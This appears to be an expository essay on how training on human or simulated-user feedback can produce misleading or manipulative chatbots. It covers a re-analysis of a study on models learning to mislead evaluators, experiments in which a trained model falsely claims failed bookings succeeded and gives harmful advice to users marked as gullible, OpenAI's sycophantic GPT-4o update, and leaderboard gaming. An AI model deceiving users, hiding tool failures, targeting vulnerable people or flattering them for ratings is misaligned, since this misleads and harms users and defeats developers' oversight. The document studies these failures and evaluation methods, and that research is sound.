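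Suppose the false positive rate had risen as it did in the original study, from 46.7% to 70.2%. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, evaluators would have approved about 24 wrong answers in every 100 outputs before training and about 20 afterwards. They would have been misled less often overall, but a given wrong answer would have been harder to catch. Only a new human study could rule out this possibility.

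The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The code limited problem descriptions and programs to 384 tokens each, which cut off 30% to 35% of the descriptions. Chandna and colleagues suggest that these limits may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read. That could explain part of the drop in readability that Wen and colleagues observed. A run with a higher output limit would test this explanation.

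The ceiling argument is much weaker for the programming result. Chandna and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 35% for the starting model. Even if the model could solve none of the problems whose descriptions were cut short, its accuracy could still have risen by about 30 points, minus whatever the limit on program length ruled out. The training reward also came from running the programs on real tests, so it did not depend on a reward model that lacked the necessary text. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the programming result. It is therefore the more robust of the two findings about training, although it depends on ten evaluators and on a reward that Wen and colleagues had modelled on those evaluators' habits.

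### The original authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues could not settle their disagreement with Wen and colleagues, so they invited a reply in the forum version of *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*. The reply describes the trained models as model organisms, which researchers deliberately build with a fault to study it. Flaws in the reward were therefore part of the design. But Wen and colleagues maintain that they neither trained nor prompted the models to deceive people, and did not explicitly reward deception. On this view, the deception was unintended even though the flaws were deliberate, because a policy that exploits a reward model will not necessarily fool people.

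They also defend the two disputed features as realistic. They write that training software often cuts long inputs short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to accept this. They hid the story from the reward model to imitate raters who lack the time to check a long text. Earlier research on debate also used judges who could not see the whole story.

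The point about hurried raters has some merit, since many real raters approve answers they can't check. But the evaluators in the study had the story and three minutes to search it, so the reward model had less access to the story than the people it stood in for. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the debate research had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations. Time pressure on raters also doesn't explain why the policy, which was supposed to find the right answer, received a tenth of the story. The reply's only explanation is that cutting inputs is common, and it gives no figures on how common.

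Chandna and colleagues also write that the original paper mentions neither feature, which suggests to them that both were mistakes. Saying that it mentions neither is slightly too strong, because a table in Wen and colleagues' appendix lists each model's input, and the story is missing from the reward model's entry. But the story is also missing from the policy's entry, although the policy received 482 tokens of it, so a reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand. The table doesn't indicate that the code cut the stories.

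One forum commenter was not persuaded by the reply. The original paper had contrasted its methods with those of studies that use rewards designed to be hacked, and had called them "standard, innocuous practices". The commenter pointed out that other researchers had cited the paper for that reason, as a case of misalignment arising naturally, and that neither they nor the commenter had understood it as a study of model organisms. The commenter still thought the paper had shown that RLHF with unintended bugs might produce a misleading model, which is a much weaker claim.

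That weaker claim seems about right for the reading task. Wen and colleagues reply that intention is a matter of degree, and that how details such as cut inputs affect deception is worth studying. Both points are reasonable, but someone deciding whether to worry about a particular system needs to know whether it is trained under similar conditions, whatever the experimenters intended. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that such misleading behavior has occurred in products trained on their users' feedback. They doubt only that this experiment shows much about how often it occurs when hired raters supply the feedback.

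### A control that should have struggled

In Wen and colleagues' positive control, correctness rose after training on true quality, which is hard to reconcile with the truncated stories. If the policy in that control also saw only 482 tokens of each story, its accuracy on the reading task should have stopped rising at 56% or 57%.

A small rise would stay below the calculated ceiling. Wen and colleagues measured the control on 160 questions, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, so a rise from 52% to 56% would be hard to distinguish from luck. A larger rise would need another explanation. The policy might have learned which choices tend to be correct from their wording alone, which would make the ceiling higher than calculated, or the control might have used longer inputs. The published exchange does not resolve which of these happened.

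Wen and colleagues could check whether the ceiling held by splitting the control's results by whether the cut story contained enough to answer the question. If accuracy rose mainly on the answerable questions, the ceiling held. A rise on the others would suggest that the wording of the answer choices gave clues, which would weaken Chandna and colleagues' claim that the policy could only guess and persuade.

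### Inexpensive checks

Simple checks would have revealed most of these problems before anyone paid an evaluator. The simplest is to count how often the model gives each answer. On 250 questions with balanced answers, a model without a preference would choose B about 50% of the time, with a standard error of 3 points. The released checkpoint chose B 88.5% of the time, about 12 standard errors higher. If the count looks suspicious, the experimenter can swap the order of the choices and ask again. A model that has understood the question will change its letter instead of repeating it out of habit. For tasks without fixed choices, such as programming, the experimenter can look for outputs that barely change from one problem to the next.

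A second check is to run the model without the passage and compare its accuracy with the accuracy it gets with the passage. If the two are about the same, the text isn't helping the model, either because the text is inadequate or because the model cannot use it. Accuracy without the passage also measures how much the wording of the choices reveals about the answer, which is the unknown $g$ in the ceiling. A score near 50% would confirm the low ceiling, and a score of 60% would partly explain the control.

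Neither of these checks identifies the fault, so the experimenter also needs to test whether the inputs are sufficient, starting with the exact text each model receives after processing. For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues added a marker to the end of every problem description and counted how often it was still there after the text was cut. For the reading task, they relied on GPT-4o's opinion of the cut stories, but GPT-4o had already seen the full versions, which may have affected its judgement. A stricter test would give a strong model or a careful person only the cut text and measure how many questions they answer correctly. This directly estimates the highest score the inputs allow, and the same test works for the reward model's inputs. If a careful reader can't tell right answers from wrong ones using what the reward model sees, the reward model has little chance of doing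 so.

Reading the code takes less work than it used to. The forum commenter asked Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in 2026, to look for bugs in the original code. It reported the cut inputs and some possible errors in the reinforcement learning algorithm, which the commenter had not verified. The cut inputs were already public knowledge by then, so this is weak evidence that the model would have found them unaided.

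A positive control takes more compute because it requires another training run. Wen and colleagues ran one, but it did not expose the fault because they checked only whether correctness rose. A policy that sees only a tenth of each story can still improve a little, and so can one that learns clues from the wording. The control would have been more useful with a target set in advance, such as a similar model's accuracy with the full story. The corrected run suggests that around 70% would have been a realistic target, at least for a newer model. A control that reached only the mid-50s would then have prompted the researchers to check their inputs.

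## Simulated users who can be manipulated

The model in Wen and colleagues' study had no information about individual evaluators, so it could exploit only weaknesses that many people share. A chatbot trained on its own users' feedback has more information about each person, because its input includes their messages and sometimes notes from earlier conversations. Companies still have good reasons to use this feedback, which is free, plentiful and closely tied to customer satisfaction. OpenAI relied partly on such feedback to train the ChatGPT update that it withdrew in 2025.

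In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training, and at the start it behaved well in nearly all the test conversations.

### Four settings

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
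|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, gambling or theft, and wants support for it | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | The user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always fails | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication | To leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to do it |
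| Politics | The user asks a question that hints at a political view | To agree strongly, even when the view is extreme |

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so the model never met the same one twice during a training run.

The feedback came from a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct told to take the user's point of view and rate each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the copy gave each one. If it put 60% on an 8 and 40% on a 5, the reply scored 6.8. In the advice setting they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, because Llama did not imitate users realistically enough. GPT-4o-mini also estimated how likely the user was to take the risky action. Users who took it had a good experience, which tended to raise their later ratings.

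Real users rate only a few conversations, and the simulated users were bad at giving feedback that sparingly. Williams and colleagues therefore gave a thumbs-up to the top sixteenth of conversations by score and a thumbs-down to the bottom sixteenth. They used these as good and bad examples and did not use the rest.

The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO), makes the model more likely to give replies like the good examples and less likely to give replies like the bad ones. Unlike the RLHF described earlier, it doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt. After each update, the model held new conversations and was trained again, until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers evaluated the version with the highest ratings, since a developer would probably release that one.

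The training reward in this design is the simulated users' approval. There is no separate reward model whose faults the policy could exploit, so any gap between reward and true quality comes from the users' own judgements. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Results were similar with a simpler training method and with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

### The booking that failed

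In one conversation, a user asks for a table for two at a rooftop restaurant to celebrate an anniversary. The booking tool returns an error because the restaurant's reservation system is down, and the error message includes an instruction not to give false information. After training, the model tells the user it has booked the table for Friday, September 13th, at 7:30 PM, and wishes the couple a wonderful evening.

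The simulated user couldn't see the error, so the claim earned a good rating. This is the hidden-error trick from the theory of partial observation. An honest reply did worse because the rating model's instructions said the user dislikes errors. The chatbot's own instructions also said that users wouldn't know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it, so training had little left to teach it beyond exploiting this fact.

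The booking setting also has the best gold label of the four. The booking tool always fails, so any claim of success is false, and a grader only has to recognise the claim. In the therapy setting, the grader has to judge how harmful a piece of advice is.

### Targeting 2% of users

In the first therapy experiments, every simulated user rewarded encouragement. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic, since many people who seek help would rather hear a difficult truth, so they mixed two kinds of user. In conversations about overspending, for example, the rating model was told that the user wanted the chatbot either to affirm the decision to overspend or to advise against it.

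The chatbot saw notes on each user's history and character, but not those instructions. The notes described users who wanted encouragement as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the others properly. One example uses two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who has shouted at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. Both send the same message, and only the character traits in their notes differ. The model praises the independent Mateo for admitting the problem and suggests looking for its causes. It tells the gullible Mateo that he should shout more often and that his wife should be more submissive.

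The harm to vulnerable users was almost the same whether they were 2% of the population or a much larger share. The LessWrong post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that the number of conversations with these users matters more than their share. In a service with a million rated conversations, 2% is 20,000 examples. Selecting extreme ratings could also give these users more influence. If they gave the highest ratings of all, they could supply up to 32% of the thumbs-up examples despite being only 2% of users.

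### What an average hides

Let $g$ be the share of conversations with users open to manipulation, $h_g$ the rate of harmful replies to them, and $h_n$ the rate for everyone else. The overall rate is

$$h = g\,h_g + (1-g)\,h_n$$

If $g$ is 2%, and a model that never gave harmful replies starts always giving them to that group and never to anyone else, the overall rate of harmful replies rises by only two percentage points. A developer who looks only at the average sees a model that behaves well 98% of the time.

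Reading a random sample is also unlikely to reveal much. The chance that $n$ conversations include at least one with a vulnerable user is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

For 40 conversations, a reasonable number to read by hand, the chance is 55%. Reaching 95% takes 149 conversations. Even then, the developer may find only one bad reply and attribute it to an occasional lapse.

Automatic grading covers more conversations but adds errors. Suppose an LLM judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies and flags every harmful one. Training would then raise the share of flagged replies from 10% to 11.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 4,700 conversations from before training and as many from after. If the developer looked only at vulnerable users, the flagged share would rise from 10% to 100%, and 20 conversations from each stage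 would be more than enough.

Results therefore need to be split by user group. Williams and colleagues could do this because they had created the groups, but a real developer doesn't know in advance which users can be manipulated. The developer could keep a message fixed, change the notes about the user, and see whether the advice changes, as the researchers did with Mateo. The developer could also read the highest-rated conversations, where exploited users are probably overrepresented. A developer who tries many splits should confirm any alarming result on new conversations, because some harmless splits will look significant by chance.

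The same arithmetic applies to rare situations. If a real booking tool failed in 2% of conversations and the model hid every failure, the other 98% would contain nothing wrong. The developer would need to select the conversations where the tool failed, which is easy if the software logs errors.

### Scores on standard tests

In the conference version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) give the trained models' scores on three public tests, where higher scores are worse. The first measures how much a user's hint changes the model's answers to quiz questions. The second measures whether the model's feedback on a poem, argument or solution changes when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The third, a toxicity test, measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic.

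| Training | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users open to manipulation | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% open to manipulation | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

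The tests detected some change in the politics model and in the therapy model trained entirely on vulnerable users. But the therapy model that targeted 2% of users and the model that lied about bookings both scored about the same as the untrained model. The advice model's scores improved, even though it had learned to lead users into risky behaviour.

The booking result is unsurprising, since none of the tests involves a failed tool. The targeted model's result is probably due to the test prompts, which contain nothing to suggest that the user is gullible. A reader of the LessWrong post asked what would happen if the tests included notes suggesting this. One of the researchers guessed that the scores would become much worse, but had not tried it. The experiment would be easy to run, and useful for any chatbot that keeps notes on its users.

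Reading a model's reasoning does not always reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy model to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. It occasionally wrote about exploiting a user's weakness, but it usually argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, but the model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts.

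### Safety data and filters

The row for added safety data shows that a remedy can improve test scores without fixing the problem. The researchers mixed examples from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, into each round of training. This did little to reduce harm, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting, the model still encouraged harmful behaviour. But it had the best scores for sycophancy in answers and for toxicity of all the models, including the untrained one, so a developer choosing by those scores would have picked it as the safest.

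Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as a filter to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried several versions, including a simple question about harm, a long list of principles and a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably across the settings.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies, yet the model still learned to produce them. The researchers think it extrapolated from the conversations the filter let through. If slightly indulgent replies consistently earn higher ratings than neutral ones, training pushes the model towards indulgence, and its replies can become more indulgent than any in the remaining data. In the therapy setting, the filter eventually rejected almost every conversation, so although it failed as a safeguard, its rejection rate would have alerted anyone monitoring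 it to a problem.

The filter in the booking setting had explicit instructions that users could not see the tool's messages and that hiding an error was deceptive. The filter largely stopped the model from claiming success, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. When a user interested in a film festival worried that reading subtitles would be tiring, the model agreed and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a pass, without mentioning that the tool had failed.

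A developer who counted false claims of success would have concluded that the filter worked. Counting how often the model told users about the failure would have caught both behaviours, because it measures whether users were told what they needed to know, however the model hid it.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

The most obvious objection is that no real person gave any feedback. The simulated users' instructions also largely determined which behaviour would earn a high rating, so it is unsurprising that the model learned it. The experiments are more informative about how quickly this training overcame the model's safety training and how precisely the model distinguished the two kinds of user.

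Williams and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic for a tool to always fail and for risky actions to always turn out well. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They argue that the result matters as long as a few real users reward harmful replies, whether because they want validation, judge only the short-term effect or cannot see what the chatbot did. Repeatedly releasing such models to real users would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They cite Wen and colleagues' study as evidence that real people can be misled too, but the re-run, which Carroll worked on, has since weakened the evidence from the reading half of that study.

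Another objection is that describing a user as gullible in the notes almost tells the model whom to exploit. The researchers tested this by using an arbitrary description instead, saying that users open to manipulation liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. It could also learn from differences in the users' messages alone, though it had more difficulty when the differences were subtle.

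When the opening messages were identical, the model could identify users open to manipulation only from their later replies. It gave harmful advice in 75% of conversations with these users and 20% of conversations with others. These follow-ups address the objection about the word "gullible", but half the users in each were open to manipulation, so they don't show that the model could find such users from subtle clues when they make up only 2% of the total. A model that made this many mistakes would also be much easier to catch, because it would give harmful advice to ordinary users too.

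The grading also has weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini judged most of the outcomes, and in the follow-ups it often counted encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful only if it could see that the user was gullible. The same reply could therefore get different verdicts for different users, which might exaggerate the difference between the groups. This can't explain cases as extreme as Mateo's, but hiding the notes from the judge would have made the comparison cleaner. GPT-4o-mini was also the filter, so any harm it missed in both roles would make the measured harm after filtering too low.

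*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. Participants preferred the sycophantic answers, and the paper warns that their positive feedback could amplify the behaviour. This supports the assumption that some real users reward validation, but it doesn't show how much training on their feedback would increase sycophancy.

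*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through successive stages of training in models whose data and methods are public, and concludes that most of it comes from the initial training on text and from imitating example answers. This fits the politics setting, where the model was already quite sycophantic before it received any feedback, but not the therapy setting, where the model rarely encouraged harm until it was trained on the users' ratings.

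## Deployed chatbots and public leaderboards

The sycophantic ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows what can happen when feedback comes from real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. It is a company's account of its own mistake, but it describes the evaluations and the launch decision in unusual detail.

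### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the week of the withdrawal. To update the model, OpenAI developed and tested many small changes separately, then combined them and evaluated the resulting model. Training began with examples of good responses and continued with reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. These covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them.

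The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory of earlier conversations and recent data, among other things. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

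### What each evaluation could have shown

| Evaluation | What it measured | Result | Could it have shown sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | Yes, with suitable prompts and grading, but no launch test tracked it |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Presumably passed, since a failure blocks a launch | Only where flattery led to a clearly dangerous answer |
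| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff's impressions of how the model behaved | Some testers felt that it was slightly off | Yes, and it gave the only warning |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Not with these measures, because flattery can raise all of them |

The offline tests would have been the easiest to fix. It might have been enough to write a few hundred prompts in which users propose bad plans and grade whether the model points out the problems. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its release process.

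The A/B test gave the new model to some users and compared their responses with those of other users. This was realistic in most ways, but the test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just started using as a reward. The ratings would therefore have risen whether the answers had become more useful or more flattering. Usage has the same problem, since people may well return more often to a chatbot that agrees with them. OpenAI also concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

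Nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the otherwise good results and launched the update, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

Some invented probabilities show why the testers' doubts deserved more weight. Suppose the A/B test had an 80% chance of a positive result whether the update was a real improvement or merely more flattering. A positive result would then not help distinguish the two. Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about 10% of good updates and 40% of flattering ones. If OpenAI had initially put the chance of a flattering update at 20%, the testers' unease should have raised it to 50%.

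Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about RLHF, is more sympathetic to the decision. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), he points out that new models often seem odd and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. He estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check, most of them apparently favourable. If testers were also uneasy about 40% of good updates, their unease would have been as uninformative as the A/B test. OpenAI's account omits how often testers had raised false alarms. The company has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

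### Which change was responsible

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes can be safe separately but not in combination. Suppose a flattering response scores −1 on the main reward and +1 on each of two new signals. If one new signal is added at 30% of the total weight, the response's total reward is −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4, so training discourages flattery. If both are added at 30% each, the total is −0.4 + 0.6 = +0.2, so training encourages it.

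This could explain why the separate tests found nothing, but OpenAI's tests of the combined model found nothing either. The example also simplifies the update, since the thumbs signal is the only new reward OpenAI described.

Lambert infers from OpenAI's description that the company probably trained a reward model to predict the thumbs ratings and that this model was too easy to overoptimise. His explanation is plausible, but OpenAI itself says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. To separate the effects of feedback, memory and fresher data, OpenAI would have to train eight models, one for each combination, and its account reports no such experiment. Without one, we can't tell which change caused the fault, but the episode does show that real users' approval can hide a serious fault in a product with many checks.

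It also doesn't show that the update made ChatGPT worse overall. Lambert says the new model may have been a much better assistant for most requests and failed only at personal reflection and debate. OpenAI published no measure of quality that would settle this.

### Measurements of sycophancy since then

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests of the fast model, OpenAI graded a random sample of responses and found 69% less sycophancy in responses to free users and 75% less in responses to paying users.

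The second measurement could have caught the April problem. It uses the same kind of A/B test, but grades what the model wrote instead of counting how many users liked it. The improvement on real traffic is close to the 64% drop on the fixed prompts, so the model probably had not just learned to handle the test prompts.

It's less clear how far to trust the grading. If OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, the model could have learned to avoid what that grader detects, such as open praise, while still agreeing with bad plans. OpenAI did compare its grader for factual errors with people, who agreed with it 75% of the time. Staff who reviewed the disagreements found that the grader tended to spot errors better than people did. The system card describes no similar check for sycophancy.

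Later documents concentrate on related harms. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) added a test of emotional reliance, graded by language models. *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's system card for an August 2026 update, reports emotional reliance in long conversations with simulated users but has no separate section on sycophancy. The two problems overlap, but a chatbot can praise a hopeless business plan without making the user emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

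Tests of the August update also gave conflicting results. On simulated conversations about self-harm, chosen to be difficult, the share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1%. OpenAI found no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments and said that it would investigate the difference. The real rate of bad responses is probably much lower than in the simulations. But because these conversations are rare, a real decline in them might not show up in an average over ordinary traffic, as with the few simulated users open to manipulation. The online result is much more reassuring if OpenAI looked specifically at conversations about self-harm.

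### From votes to a ranking

Chatbot Arena, whose data Wen and colleagues used to train a reward model, is a site that publicly ranks models by visitors' votes. Visitors compare two models without knowing which they are, then vote for one or declare a tie. The site's operators were called LMSYS, then LMArena, and are now called Arena.

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The operators instead use the Bradley–Terry model, the same logistic rule that turns reward-model scores into preferences. They give each model a score and adjust all the scores together until they best predict the votes. On the Arena's scale,

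$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S_B - S_A)/400}}$$

A model with a 10-point lead wins 51.4% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%. Two models that were never matched against each other can still be compared through opponents they have in common.

The scores measure how often a model wins votes and are calculated without gold labels, so a convincing wrong answer counts as much as a correct one. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users do both when they give ChatGPT thumbs ratings or vote in the Arena.

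### Controlling for style

In 2024 the operators tried to separate what the models wrote from how they presented it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a regression that adds four features of each pair of answers to the scores: length, and the numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. The difference in each feature is

$$z = \frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

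Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. After rescaling the features so that their effects are comparable, the regression fits

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

Each $\beta$ is a model's strength with style held fixed, and each $\gamma$ is the effect of one style feature. The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes between equally strong models. This is equivalent to about 43 points on the Arena's scale, while the same increase in any of the other features adds 3 to 5.

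The correction moved some models a long way. Models can share a rank, and four of those below started in joint sixth place.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
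| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini and GPT-4o mini, both small versions of larger models, had ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but ended up well below it. Users had prompted the analysis by complaining that the ranking did not match their experience, so the new order was roughly what they expected.

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. If long answers win partly because they show their reasoning, which also makes them more often correct, then controlling for style removes some real quality from models' scores. The fixed-length comparison of training rewards could have the same problem. The coefficients also depend on what else is in the regression. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when LMSYS controlled only for formatting, but 0.031 when it also controlled for length. Adding a measure of how well answers explain their reasoning might reduce the coefficient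 for length in the same way.

The opposite error is also possible. A model that wins votes with invented citations or a confident tone keeps that advantage, because none of the four features measures either one. LMArena later added emoji and positive or negative sentiment to the controls in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, but it acknowledges that this version is still observational and may miss other confounds.

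An experiment can estimate the effect of length better. For its health tests, which grade answers against a checklist, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings to see how much length alone raised the score. Because the same models wrote both the shorter and longer answers, differences between models could not distort the estimate. On the test for clinicians, OpenAI then subtracted 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 56.6 to 54.0, because its answers averaged 2,894 characters. The adjustment could still penalise useful detail.

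### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of one of the models, Maverick. That score put the experimental version in second place, but the version that people could download was a different one.

In a response quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to update its rules. The downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta had labelled the tested version "Experimental", and the rules did not specifically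 forbid customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out.

The gap between second and 32nd place is strong evidence that a developer can raise a model's ranking by tuning it for the voters, but weaker evidence that the tuning exploited them. With style control, the experimental version fell only to fifth place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Length and formatting therefore probably explain only part of the gap. The rest could come from an enthusiastic tone, which the controls did not cover, or from better answers. A researcher with the text of the published battles could check the factual and coding answers and compare how often voters chose wrong ones from each version.

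### The best of many variants

A provider can also get a higher score by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that does best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of about two million battles. In a sample of battles they collected themselves between January and March 2025, they found 27 anonymous variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Counting the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks raised Meta's total to 43. The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, a competing developer with models on the leaderboard.

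Suppose a provider tests ten equally good variants, and each variant's Arena score has a standard error of 10 points. Reaching that precision takes roughly 1,200 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant's score will be about 15 points too high.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess in the best score |
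|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A lead of 15 points means winning only 52% of votes, a difference too small for an ordinary user to notice. But it can change a model's rank because many models have similar scores. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

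Arena replied that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, and this noise is what lets a provider raise its published score by reporting only the higher of the two. For the larger model, luck is less likely to explain the whole 38-point difference, which is a little over twice its standard error if the intervals are the usual 95% ones.

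### How large the effect is

The main dispute was over a simulation. In one place, Singh and colleagues reported that testing ten variants produced a gain of about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 produced a gain of about 50. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above roughly supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high, or 12 if a third of the votes were ties.

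A technical note supporting the reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains why the simulation gave a larger number. The simulated variants differed in score by an amount that the researchers had chosen, and this choice determined the result. The note also objects that the simulation combines the benefit of picking a better variant with the benefit of picking a lucky one. If the variants' true scores have standard deviation $\tau$ and the measurements have standard error $\sigma$, the best of ten has an average lead of

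$$1.54\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

A share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the best variant's apparent lead over the average is real. With $\tau$ at 20 points and $\sigma$ at 10, the apparent lead is 34 points, of which 27 or 28 are real and about 7 are luck.

The Arena argues that fresh votes soon remove the effect of luck on a model's score, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Both points are fair, but the "best" model on a leaderboard is the one most likely to win votes. Suppose two variants are equally accurate, but one is more persuasive when it is wrong. The more persuasive one will tend to win, and fresh votes from similar people will confirm its lead. Selecting among variants can therefore exploit human ratings even if nobody trains on the votes, just as best-of-n sampling can overoptimise a reward model without any training.

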